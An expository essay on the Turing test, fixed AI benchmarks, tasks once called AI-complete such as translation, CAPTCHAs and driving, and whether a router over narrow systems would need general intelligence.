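Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen used Turing's three-party format in an experiment with nearly 500 participants, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each judge wrote to a person and a language model on a split screen, then decided after five minutes, or 15 in a replication, which was the person. When the models had instructions to play a particular character, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 36% of the time and LLaMa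 38%.

The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or history. The experiment also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. Judges took ELIZA for the person 23% of the time, slightly more often than the far more knowledgeable GPT-4o, at 21%. The scores therefore don't rank these systems by how well they answer questions. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because models already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and he says the models won by making the mistakes a person would make.

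Other evidence suggests that judges pay attention mainly to style. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that statistical models could use differences in two parties' language to predict which one a judge would pick as human, whether the machine was GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Five minutes is a short time to look for a weakness. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail because its training data contain relatively little Finnish and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They let the model write its own instructions from the game description given to the human players, and added only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the person's.

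At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, that the judges do no better than chance. But with so few judges, the data are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. And although the games were long, the median judge asked only five questions, and every player was answering someone else's questions at the same time.

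The judges' performance depended on what they looked for. Segersven and Henttonen scored each approach by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Judges who relied on language, often taking slang as a sign of a person, scored −0.35. Those who looked for memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, but they did so in only 24 of the 178 exchanges, too few to rule out luck. One question was what advice the respondent would give to their ten-year-old self, which anyone can answer and no one can get wrong. If most questions are like this, a machine can pass without solving any hard problems.

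Larger studies have extended the method beyond conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including word association and image captioning, with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges. Each task had a fixed form, so the judges could compare answers but couldn't ask harder follow-up questions.

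The strength of a Turing test depends on the judge, and judging well may be as hard as answering well. Yampolskiy lists judging a Turing test among the problems that are probably AI-complete, and credits the suggestion to Shahaf and Amir. Machines have so far been poor judges, at least of speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

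### Exams written in advance

Exams with known answers avoid the problem of polite judges, because a reply such as "Sorry, I did law" gets no marks. Their weakness is that someone chooses the questions before interacting with the machine.

*A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Chutchev, 2010) treats the judge and the human witness as two fixed programs and proves that, for any such pair, some machine passes the test while ignoring every question. The machine contains a simulation of the whole test in which the witness's program takes the places of both the human and the machine. It recites the simulated witness's answers, so the judge receives identical answers from both sides and can't tell them apart. Chutchev also proves that no general procedure can construct such a machine from a description of the judge and the witness.

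The result is reversed if the machines are fixed before the judge and witness are chosen. Chutchev proves that one judge and witness can expose every machine in a very large class, those with a limit on how long each answer takes. He numbers the machines and has the witness give an nth answer that differs from the nth machine's. Whoever goes second has the advantage, so a judge does better after studying the machine, and developers do better against a fixed exam because they can train on similar questions or, if the exam leaks, on the same ones.

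GPQA Diamond is a well-known fixed exam of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues, who published GPQA in 2023, wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web. On the full set, experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour per question with internet access and scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. In November 2025, Google reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on the Diamond set. That is better than most experts do in their own subjects, but each question has four options and one agreed answer. The score doesn't show how the model would do without the options, or whether it would point out that a question was confused.

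Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions by specialists in over a hundred subjects. Its organisers tried each proposed question on leading models from 2024 and rejected those that the models could answer, so the exam was adversarial only towards those models. This selection made low scores likely, and the best of those models scored under 10%. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. No individual could come close to a full score across so many subjects, so the exam's standard is closer to HumanBest than to an average person. It accepts only short answers that a grader can check, which excludes most questions people ask one another.

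Neither exam distinguishes an honest "I don't know" from a confident mistake. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, counts the two separately. In September 2025 OpenAI used it to compare two of its models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

O4-mini ranks slightly ahead when only right answers count, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Most people would get few of these obscure questions right, but they would usually know that they didn't know the answer. An evaluation of whether a system can stand in for a careful person therefore has to count wrong answers as well as right ones.

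All these scores are averages over a particular list of questions, and an average can hide failures that a hostile judge would find. A system that answers 99.9% of a large set of questions correctly has about an 82% chance of making no mistakes on an exam of 200 questions drawn at random from that set, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. But a judge who has learned what the failures have in common can expose one with a single question. The judge can also ask a kind of question that nobody has asked before, as people do in ordinary conversation.

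People fail under hostile questioning too, and most of us will accept a false premise if it comes quickly enough. A fair comparison would give skilled questioners the same time to study a machine and a group of human specialists, then count how often they find a question that defeats each side. The judges in the Turing tests questioned people and machines together, but they were trying to identify the person. The exam writers were looking for hard questions, but they had to choose them before the newer models existed.

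## Which other tasks were called AI-complete, and how have those claims fared?

Researchers have also called translation, vision, driving and many other tasks AI-complete, and engineers have since built commercial products that do several of them. How these tasks have fared is the closest thing to experimental evidence on whether a narrow system can do a job that seemed to need general intelligence.

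### Shapiro's list

Shapiro's argument that language needs encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore general intelligence, comes from a list of four areas. Yampolskiy quotes his reasons for the other three:

- Problem solving takes in all of AI, because any area that researchers investigate consists of problems to solve.
- Knowledge representation and reasoning, which means storing facts explicitly and deriving new ones from them, are together necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.
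- Vision may need general intelligence, and correct interpretation of images implies it, "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

*Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro's later revision of the same article, adds learning and robotics to the list of AI-complete tasks. The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence, so researchers could build one and send it to school. To cope with new circumstances, an intelligent robot must be able to solve problems and learn.

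Most of these reasons depend on how broadly someone defines the area. Interpreting an image can mean telling a cat from a burglar, as a doorbell camera does, or working out from the banners in an old photograph what the crowd was protesting about, as a historian might, but only the historian's task needs wide knowledge. Problem solving is AI-complete almost by definition, since Shapiro counts every task as a problem.

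Yampolskiy lists fifteen candidates that he had not yet proved AI-complete. They include dreaming, foreign policy and keeping biomedical vocabularies up to date. He cites Wikipedia for two of them, translation and software brittleness.

### Speech, programming and chess

Yampolskiy does give a reduction for speech understanding, the one that uses text-to-speech software, and Shahaf and Amir had proposed a similar one. The reduction works only if the speech oracle can both recognize the words and answer the question. Dictation software only recognizes the words, so it can transcribe a question about a contract perfectly without being able to answer it.

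Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into code that meets every requirement, stated or not. For example, students writing a program to play noughts and crosses know that it shouldn't take an hour over each move, even if the assignment doesn't mention speed. To reduce the Turing test to programming, he takes each sentence the judge types and asks the programming oracle for a program that would reply as an average person would. The program could be a single line that prints the reply, so the oracle has to generate the reply when it writes the program. Programming is therefore at least as hard as the Turing test.

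He calls it AI-hard but not AI-complete, because some requests are beyond people. His example, "Write a program to pass Turing Test", now looks weak, but a client could still ask for a program that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

Chess fails Yampolskiy's test because the board is too small to encode a long question, and he finds it unsurprising that chess was one of AI's greatest successes. But board size can't fully explain why specialised programs succeed at games. A go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which is enough to encode a question of over a hundred letters, yet the specialised program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Yampolskiy's test also requires that a solution to the problem answer the encoded question. A go program returns a move, and nobody knows how to arrange the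 stones so that the best move answers a question such as which clause of a contract contradicts another.

Image understanding passes both parts of the test if it includes answering a question printed on a photographed page, but not if the system only has to label the photograph "document".

### Six tasks and their scores

Translation was thought to need general intelligence before the term "AI-complete" existed. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could translate arbitrary text well. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen here, but a translator can only tell this by knowing roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are.

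The same sentence illustrates word-sense disambiguation, or deciding which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. Nancy Ide and Jean Véronis wrote in 1998 that people had described this task as AI-complete because it seemed to need common sense and encyclopedic knowledge. Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. These are sentences, like the one about the sofa and the door, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. They test commonsense knowledge, which is on Yampolskiy's list.

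Shapiro and the Jargon File both listed vision as AI-complete. Yampolskiy proposed AI-complete versions of von Ahn and colleagues' CAPTCHAs. The claim about driving came later. Elon Musk argued in a 2022 interview that a self-driving car needs a solution to AI in the real world, because people designed roads for human eyes and brains.

The table gives one test for each task, with word senses and Winograd schemas on separate rows. The translation results come from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI reported its own image and programming scores, and researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, calculated the crash figure.

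| Task | Test | Best systems | People | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole documents, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs | In the top group for 6 of 15 pairs | Specialist terms, non-standard text |
| Word senses | Standard English collection | 82% in 2021, by a specialised system | Annotators agree about 80% of the time | Rare meanings |
| Winograd schemas | Original set of 273 | 90% in 2019 | Over 90% | Little on this set |
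| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | GPT-5, 84% | Experts, 76% to 89% | Some simple perception, such as reading clocks |
| CAPTCHAs | Grids of photographs | 100% in 2024, by a specialised system | About 81% | New kinds of puzzle |
| Driving | 56.7 million miles with no driver | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers | The comparison group | Unusual events, places outside the service area |
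| Programming | 2025 world finals for university teams | OpenAI's models, 12 of 12 problems | Best team, 11 of 12 | Unstated requirements |

The gaps in the last column can be large. On ClockBench, a clock-face reading test released in September 2025, people scored 89% and the best model 13%. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best model at about 50%. Children learn to read clocks in primary school, but models that could not do it were already answering university exam questions about diagrams.

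Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has chosen, and they can ask a person for help. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars generally treated dark junctions as four-way stops, but some of them asked remote staff to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow and cars blocked streets. In Shahaf and Amir's terms, the person's share of the work is small on an ordinary day and rises sharply when something unusual happens to the whole city.

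Programming contest problems state every requirement and come with tests that settle whether a solution is right, but ordinary programming has requirements that nobody writes down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may have fallen since, but the result shows that a test can leave out much of Yampolskiy's definition.

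### Translation

The longest series of measurements comes from WMT, an annual conference where competitors translate the same unseen texts. In 2018 Microsoft announced that a dedicated translation program had matched people on Chinese news, based on judges who rated the sentences one at a time. When Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare whole documents, the translators preferred the human versions. A program that translates each sentence separately can't use a playpen mentioned in one sentence to interpret "pen" in the next.

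Human translators kept their lead for a few more years. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both human and machine translations. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues made the test harder. They selected many of the texts with a program that estimates difficulty, and they gave competitors whole documents or long extracts, including newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, an amateur story and automatic transcripts of YouTube videos. Professional annotators still placed the human translation in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs.

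However, Kim and colleagues found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. The models beat the translators the organisers had hired, but this doesn't show that they would beat an excellent literary translator who had a month to work. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge ranked translations that people made by correcting machine output above those they wrote from scratch. This may mean that people still improve machine translations, or that the judge penalises the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch.

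The tests also leave out much of what translators do. Kocmi and colleagues chose subjects that annotators without specialist training could assess, which rules out most medical texts, such as the ciclosporin prescription. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, from the German university FAU, reports that models were well behind human experts at following expert terminology in English–Turkish scientific texts. And a test can become too easy. *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere's report on its translation model, describes a widely used test from 2024 as mostly "solved" and the 2026 WMT test as significantly harder.

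Errors are also common outside the competitions. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) analysed 5,000 translations of real-world text by their previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. They say their new model reduced the share of texts with mistranslations by 43%, which still leaves many.

A comparison on the 2026 WMT texts bears on whether translation needs a general model. AI judges gave two general models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 89 points out of 100, and the commercial service Microsoft Translator 67. But Hy-MT3, a model specialised for translation, got 86 without the extra reasoning steps that the two general models used. A different AI judge gave another specialised model, Index-Translate, 82 points, the same as GPT-6.1-Sol and slightly more than Opus 5.5.

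These scores may be unreliable, since Tencent ran the comparison and AI judges can differ from people. In the 2025 competition, a system that led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair did considerably worse with human annotators. Human judgments are noisy too. In one test, ten annotators who had specialised in English rated three translations of each text. On average, their ratings matched an expert-revised standard on which of two translations was better only 55% of the time.

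Even so, a specialised translator seems to come close to the best general models, though it is less clear how narrow such a translator is. Kocmi and colleagues report that most competitors in 2025 used large language models, usually by fine-tuning them, or training them further for one purpose. The resulting system only has to translate, but the original model learned from text on almost every subject. Translation may need broad knowledge, as Bar-Hillel argued, but a program may be able to have that knowledge, which he thought impossible.

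### CAPTCHAs

By 2014 a program could pass distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Google researchers reported that a neural network they had built to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest category of the company's own CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, people solved distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 50% to 84% accuracy, which is lower than the figure reported for Google's network.

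Before programs could do this reliably, spammers used people as oracles. Yampolskiy describes services that paid workers in developing countries to solve the puzzles, and others that rewarded visitors with pornographic pictures.

Websites turned to grids of photographs where visitors must click every square with, say, a traffic light. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich adapted an existing object-detection program to the task, and it solved all the challenges they gave it. General models did worse when the research company Roundtable tried three of them on the same kind of CAPTCHA in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 succeeded only 28% of the time, partly because it spent so long reasoning that the challenge expired.

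So a program that could do little except find objects in pictures beat models that could also translate and write code. The task didn't require broad knowledge or a solution to the rest of AI. Breaking the test did require progress in recognising images, so the guarantee that von Ahn and colleagues wanted held, but only for one narrow skill.

Designers can always think of another puzzle, though. Open CaptchaWorld, released in May 2025, contains 20 kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, including tasks such as rotating an object to match a picture or counting items in a scene. People solved 93% of them, and the best AI agent solved 40%. A specialist could probably write a program for each of the 20 kinds, but those programs wouldn't solve a new kind. The open-ended task of passing every quick test that most people pass is much closer to AI-complete than any particular CAPTCHA.

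### Three explanations of the record

One explanation is that these tasks were never AI-complete, and researchers wrongly assumed that hard tasks required general intelligence. If so, narrow systems should be able to do them in full. Photo CAPTCHAs fit this explanation best. Object recognition also fits, since in 2015 a specialised network labelled the photographs in the ImageNet collection with fewer errors than a trained person had made. Driving fits partly. Waymo's cars are narrow systems, and they have fewer serious crashes than people do. But they work in chosen areas with human help available, and Musk's claim was about driving wherever a person could.

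Another explanation is that the benchmarks tested only a restricted version of each task. If so, a system that scores very well should fail when someone lifts the restriction. The 2018 translation program did so when the judges read whole documents. Word-sense disambiguation shows the same pattern. Specialised systems passed 80% on the standard collection in 2020, about the rate at which human annotators agree with one another. Marco Maru and colleagues then collected the cases that all the leading systems had got wrong, and built a new test from other subjects, on which the systems scored much lower. Shapiro had given a reason to expect this trouble with language. He wrote that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can't be any for programs either.

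The remaining explanation is that the label was roughly right, because the same general models solved many of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the translation competition, and in 2025 a version of the same model solved 10 of the 12 problems at the programming finals. This alone is weak evidence, because a general model can also do tasks that don't need general intelligence, such as addition. The relevant tasks are those that specialised systems could not do before general ones arrived.

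Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun problems, were also called AI-complete. At a contest in 2016, the best purpose-built program got 58% on similar problems. In 2019 GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, got 71% on the original schemas. Another language model reached 90% that year after further training on about 40,000 similar sentences. Both language models needed general training first, and the specialised training then added a good deal.

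Programming gives a cleaner comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024 OpenAI entered a model in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, using strategies its engineers had hand-designed for the event, and it finished around the middle. OpenAI later reported that o3, a more general model, scored high enough for a gold medal on the same problems under the same limits without those strategies. The specialised engineering was therefore unnecessary, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was also stronger overall.

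Specialised systems were the first to do well at identifying word senses, and in 2025 Domenico Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched them. The general models also held up better across subjects and levels of difficulty, and could explain in their own words what a word meant in its sentence with up to 98% accuracy. Since specialised systems score about as well on the standard test, that test doesn't require generality. The general models' advantage on harder material suggests that generality helps with the unrestricted task.

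On this evidence, the explanation depends on the task. Photo CAPTCHAs were never AI-complete. The standard tests of word senses and Winograd schemas were restricted versions of harder tasks. Translating arbitrary text and programming from an ordinary description come closest to deserving the label, but only in the sense that they need broad knowledge. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that solving one task would solve all the others, since models that outperformed the best university team at programming were still misreading clocks.

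Translation does have some claim to the label in Chow's sense, in which the methods for building one solver carry over to the rest. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's general models, and tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. Their program could do little besides translate, but later models used its design to answer questions, write code and describe pictures. This is a strong example of the transfer Chow had in mind, but it doesn't establish that translation is as hard as everything else. Biologists have also used transformers to predict protein shapes, and the design needed far more data and computing power before it produced a general model.

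### When a solved task stops counting

Many people in the field suspect that critics stop counting a task as needing intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an odd paradox. A popular version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, is attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Shapiro's example is SAINT, James Slagle's program from the early 1960s, which solved integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students. People considered it AI at the time, but once companies sold software that did much more, many no longer thought of such software as a product of AI research. Shapiro traces this to an old definition of the field as the attempt to make computers do what, until recently, only people could do. Under that definition, AI "is left with only its failures" because a task no longer counts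 as AI once computers can do it.

The explanation that these tasks were never AI-complete is probably in part an excuse that people make afterwards, but it can be checked, because a solver for an AI-complete task should help with other tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had chips designed for chess and was no help with translation or vision. That gave people who had thought chess needed general intelligence good reason to change their minds about chess without changing their standard for intelligence.

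The same check makes the recent successes harder to dismiss. When one model translates, solves contest programming problems and answers questions about photographs, a critic has to explain why the same training was enough for all three. It isn't enough to say that translation turned out to need only statistics about words, or that contest programming turned out to need only practice on old problems, because each explanation covers only one task.

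## Why would a router over narrow systems be as hard as general intelligence?

One objection to replacing general intelligence with a router over specialised programs is that a router able to cover everything people do would itself need most of that intelligence. An engineer might hope for such a replacement because specialised programs have beaten general models at photo CAPTCHAs and come close to them at translation. Several writers have come close to stating the objection, but there is no standard paper on it, and none of them set it out as a reduction between two problems. The exact version is a reconstruction from their remarks and the definitions of complexity theory.

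### Earlier versions

In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, Dembski comes closest to answering this question. He is a mathematician and philosopher who doubts that machines will ever match people, and he asks readers to imagine a library with an algorithm for every well-defined problem, including champion programs for chess, go and quizzes. He argues that the library still wouldn't be intelligent, because it would need a "master algorithm" to match the programs to situations as they arise. He calls this component a homunculus, after the little person whom bad theories of perception put inside the head to look at incoming signals. One of his examples is a kind of chess in which knights move like bishops and bishops like knights. A master algorithm that sent this game to the ordinary chess program would get back illegal moves.

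Dembski supports his view with a remark from Descartes, who thought that reason was a universal instrument, while a machine needed a special adaptation for every action. Descartes doubted that any machine could hold enough adaptations to cover every action. This leaves open how a machine that did have enough would choose among them.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky expected any powerful problem-solving program to contain many methods. At each step, the program would have to decide which aspect of the problem to work on and then which method to use, since trying them all would rarely be practical. To do this, it would have to recognise what kind of problem it was facing, and Minsky considered methods usually "worthless without classification schemes" for telling when they apply. He treated this as a research problem, and the paper describes ways to approach it.

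Dembski is more pessimistic, saying that success on specific problems brings no progress toward a master algorithm and that there is no reason to think one exists. He also warns that it wouldn't help to make the homunculus another library run by a deeper homunculus. *AI is not enough*, a forum post, extends this regress and concludes that something non-algorithmic must make the first choice. But the regress stops at any router that nobody has to select. A telephone exchange doesn't need a second exchange to choose it, because engineers connected it once and every call goes through it.

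Dembski also relies on the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and Bill Macready, which show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. But people don't meet all possible problems equally often, and they match methods to the ones they do meet well enough to get by. His practical evidence is also out of date, since he described accurate translation as a dud for AI. These arguments don't show that a master algorithm is impossible. The remaining claim is that it is about as hard to build as general intelligence. Reductions are the tool for comparing the difficulty of two problems in this way.

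### From routing to answering

Let S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ be the narrow systems, which together form the library. A router R takes a query x and returns a number from 1 to n, and the chosen system then answers. The combined system's answer is

A(x) = S_R(x)(x),

where S_R(x) is the system whose number the router returned. If x is "What is 48 times 17?", the router returns the calculator's number and the calculator returns 816. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, define a router in the same way, although their systems are language models and their aim is to save money by using the expensive ones sparingly.

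A router is perfect if it picks a system that answers correctly whenever there is one. Now suppose that the library has full coverage, so that at least one system gives a good answer to any question a person could answer, and that the systems are cheap to build and quick to run. Anyone with a perfect router could then answer all these questions. They would give the query to the router, run the system it names and return the result. In the notation for reductions,

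question answering ≤ₜ routing.

The conversion calls the router once and otherwise runs only programs that need little compute. Human-level question answering is AI-complete, at least for tasks given in writing, so routing over such a library is AI-hard.

Since the question is whether engineers would save any work, it helps to write the same argument in terms of effort. Let G be the least work with which anyone could build a human-level answerer, by any method. Let N be the work of building the whole library, K the work of building a perfect router for it, and c the work of connecting the two. With full coverage, the library and the router make a human-level answerer, so

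G ≤ N + K + c, and therefore K ≥ G − N − c.

Suppose G is 10,000 person-years, the library takes 200 and the connecting code takes one. The router then takes at least 9,799. If the library takes 9,000 instead, the router may take as little as 999. Nobody knows what G is, but the argument that the router must be hard gets weaker as the library takes up a larger share of G.

If the router and every narrow system were easy to build, general intelligence would be easy to build too. So anyone who thinks general intelligence is hard must expect either the library of narrow systems or the router to be hard to build, or accept that some questions will go unanswered.

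### From answering to routing

"Which of these systems should take this query?" is itself a question. If a person could answer it after reading a description of each system, a human-level question answerer could too. Routing therefore reduces to question answering wherever a person could do the routing. In those cases the two problems are equally hard, and routing over a library that has full coverage and takes little compute to run is AI-complete as well as AI-hard.

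People can often route a query they couldn't answer. Most of us would send a question about tomorrow's rain to the weather model without being able to forecast rain, and a long multiplication to the calculator without working it out.

In other cases, people can't tell which system to use. Suppose two translation programs are equally good on average but make mistakes on different sentences. Nobody can tell which program will fail on a particular sentence before seeing the translations, but a perfect router would have to choose correctly every time. Today's language models are often like this, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) suggests that there is no reliable way to determine which queries to send to each. A perfect router can therefore be harder to build than a general intelligence, although a router that only has to choose as well as a careful person is no harder, because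 a general intelligence could do its job.

### Two systems that answer without reading

A library of two systems can cover every yes-or-no question that has a right answer. S₁ always prints "yes", and S₂ always prints "no". Each is one line of code and would be useless by itself, but for any such question, one of them prints the right answer.

A perfect router over this library returns 1 exactly when the answer is yes. If the query is whether clause 14 of a contract contradicts clause 3, the router has to do all the legal reasoning, because neither system does any. If the query is whether a given program will ever stop, the router has to do what Turing proved no program can do in every case, so nobody can build a perfect router even for a library of two one-line programs.

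Yampolskiy's definitions allow a reduction to do the work itself without this being apparent. Here the router's work can't be hidden, because anyone can read both systems and see that they contribute nothing. N is close to zero, and the router has to supply everything needed to answer yes-or-no questions.

A router that outputs a single bit can still be hard to build, because the length of an output is a poor guide to the work needed to produce it. A verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" is only one bit, but reaching it can take a lot of work. Many one-bit answers can also be combined into a longer one. Suppose a question has several correct replies of up to 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space. Someone could ask the router whether the first character of the alphabetically first correct reply is in the first half of the alphabet, then keep halving the options. Five questions are enough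 to identify each character, since there are 27 symbols and 2⁵ is 32, so 500 calls to the router spell out the whole reply. A perfect yes-or-no router could therefore be used to write a correct reply to any such question, as long as it is definite which replies are correct.

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby measured selection in bits. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. By this measure, the secretary selects far more than he does. But the directory is alphabetical, so finding the number takes a few seconds, while it may be very hard to know which plumber will do the better job. Bits measure how many possibilities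 a choice rules out, not how hard it is to choose well.

Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* concludes that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete, because "interface matters". Its example is a perfect translator of mathematics books. Even if the translator understood the mathematics deeply, nobody could ask it to prove a theorem, because it only accepts books and only returns translations. This objection does not apply to routing, because a router accepts any query. With the yes-or-no library it returns only one bit per call, but the 500 calls show that those bits can be combined into a longer answer.

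### The best rule for choosing

No real router is perfect, so it is useful to know which rule would do best on average. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the best router within a given budget chooses the system with the lowest expected loss on the query, after adding a charge for cost. When answers are simply right or wrong, it picks the system i that gives the smallest value of

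P(Sᵢ(x) is wrong | x) + λcᵢ.

The first term is the probability that system i gets this query wrong. The cost of running it is cᵢ, and λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money.

For example, suppose a small model costs 1 unit, a large one costs 10, and λ is 0.01. On a hard query, the small model is wrong with probability 0.30 and the large one with probability 0.10. Adding λ times the cost gives totals of 0.31 and 0.20, so the query goes to the large model. On an easy query, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 and the totals are 0.03 and 0.11, so the query goes to the small model.

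If money is no object, λ is zero and the rule becomes

R*(x) = the i that maximises P(Sᵢ(x) is correct | x).

The router should choose the system most likely to be correct on x. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) proposes that routers are limited because they must estimate each model's chance of being right before any of them has answered.

For the yes-or-no library, the chance that S₁ is correct is the chance that the answer is yes. The best rule is to choose S₁ when "yes" is more likely than "no", which is the same rule anyone would use to answer the question directly. Learning more about the two systems wouldn't help, so following the rule amounts to solving x.

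The rule is much easier to apply when one of the narrow systems is a calculator. A working calculator will almost certainly get 4,871 × 629 right, and a router can rely on this without having any idea of the product. It only needs to recognise a multiplication and have a record of how well calculators do on them. How much easier it is to route a query than to answer it therefore depends on how well each system's reliability can be predicted from the kind of query alone.

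Minsky saw the danger of circularity here. Ideally, a program would sort problems by which methods can solve them. But if it needs that classification to decide whether to run a method, it can't get the classification by running the method to see if it works. Designers therefore rely on features that roughly indicate which methods will work, and accept some errors.

The obvious features of a query are often poor guides to which model it needs. *Brick* (2026) criticises commercial routers for sorting queries by subject, which groups a request for a simple calculator program with a question about the Riemann zeta function, although they need very different models. It also criticises them for judging difficulty by length or technical vocabulary. A one-line question may be an unsolved problem, and a very long prompt may ask for a trivial change to a document.

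A router can do better if it sees more than the query. A classical result in decision theory is that extra information never makes the best decision worse on average, and *SWE-Router* (2026) applies this to programming tasks. A cheap model starts the task, and the router reads the partial attempt before deciding whether to bring in a stronger model. The best possible result improves whenever the attempt gives information about which model to use. A partial attempt doesn't help with the yes-or-no library, because S₁ always prints the same answer.

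### Queries that need several systems

Even a perfect router would fail on the Portuguese prescription if it could only select a program. The translation program would return the prescription in English without answering the question. The drug database has no entry for a paragraph of Portuguese, and the calculator would report an error. No single program answers the query, so the query's coverage is zero, although the three programs together contain nearly everything needed.

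A controller can use all three in the right order, but it also has a lot to do between the calls. It has to see that the query contains two questions, find the drug's name in the translation, and look up both matters in the database. When it notices that the dose depends on an illness nobody has mentioned, it has to work out the illness from the prescription or ask. It also has to write a reply that combines the warning and the dose. Dembski's master algorithm and Minsky's program, which first decides what to work on and then how, are both closer to a controller than to a router.

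The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With 100 tools and 10 steps, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences of tools. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, and this ignores the choice of what to pass from one tool to the next. Trying everything would also require a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is right.

That number shows why blind search is impractical, but it doesn't measure how hard planning is. Most of the sequences make no sense, because a calculator can't do anything with a paragraph of text and translating the same page three times is pointless. If only three tools make sense at each step, the number falls to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which a computer can search quickly. But something has to determine which three make sense in a given situation, and that takes the search-control knowledge that Mallery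 said expert systems need.

A long plan also has more chances to go wrong. If a controller makes ten decisions and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole plan is right only about 60% of the time. A controller that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better, but noticing them is a further ability it needs.

The earlier definitions still work if we count each sequence of tools as a system. The library then has 10²⁰ members, almost none of which anyone had to build separately, and it covers much more than the 100 tools alone. But the router now has a harder choice, because it must choose among 10²⁰ options.

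Ashby pointed out that any random sequence, if it is long enough, contains all the answers. A child who doodles 13 symbols, each one of 50 possible signs, may write down a correct trigonometric equation, since there are only about 2⁷³ such strings. He calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out this equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. The collisions therefore cover short mathematical truths very well. But the child isn't a mathematician, because the child is just as ready to write down false equations. Ashby says that a child becomes less productive and more selective with experience.

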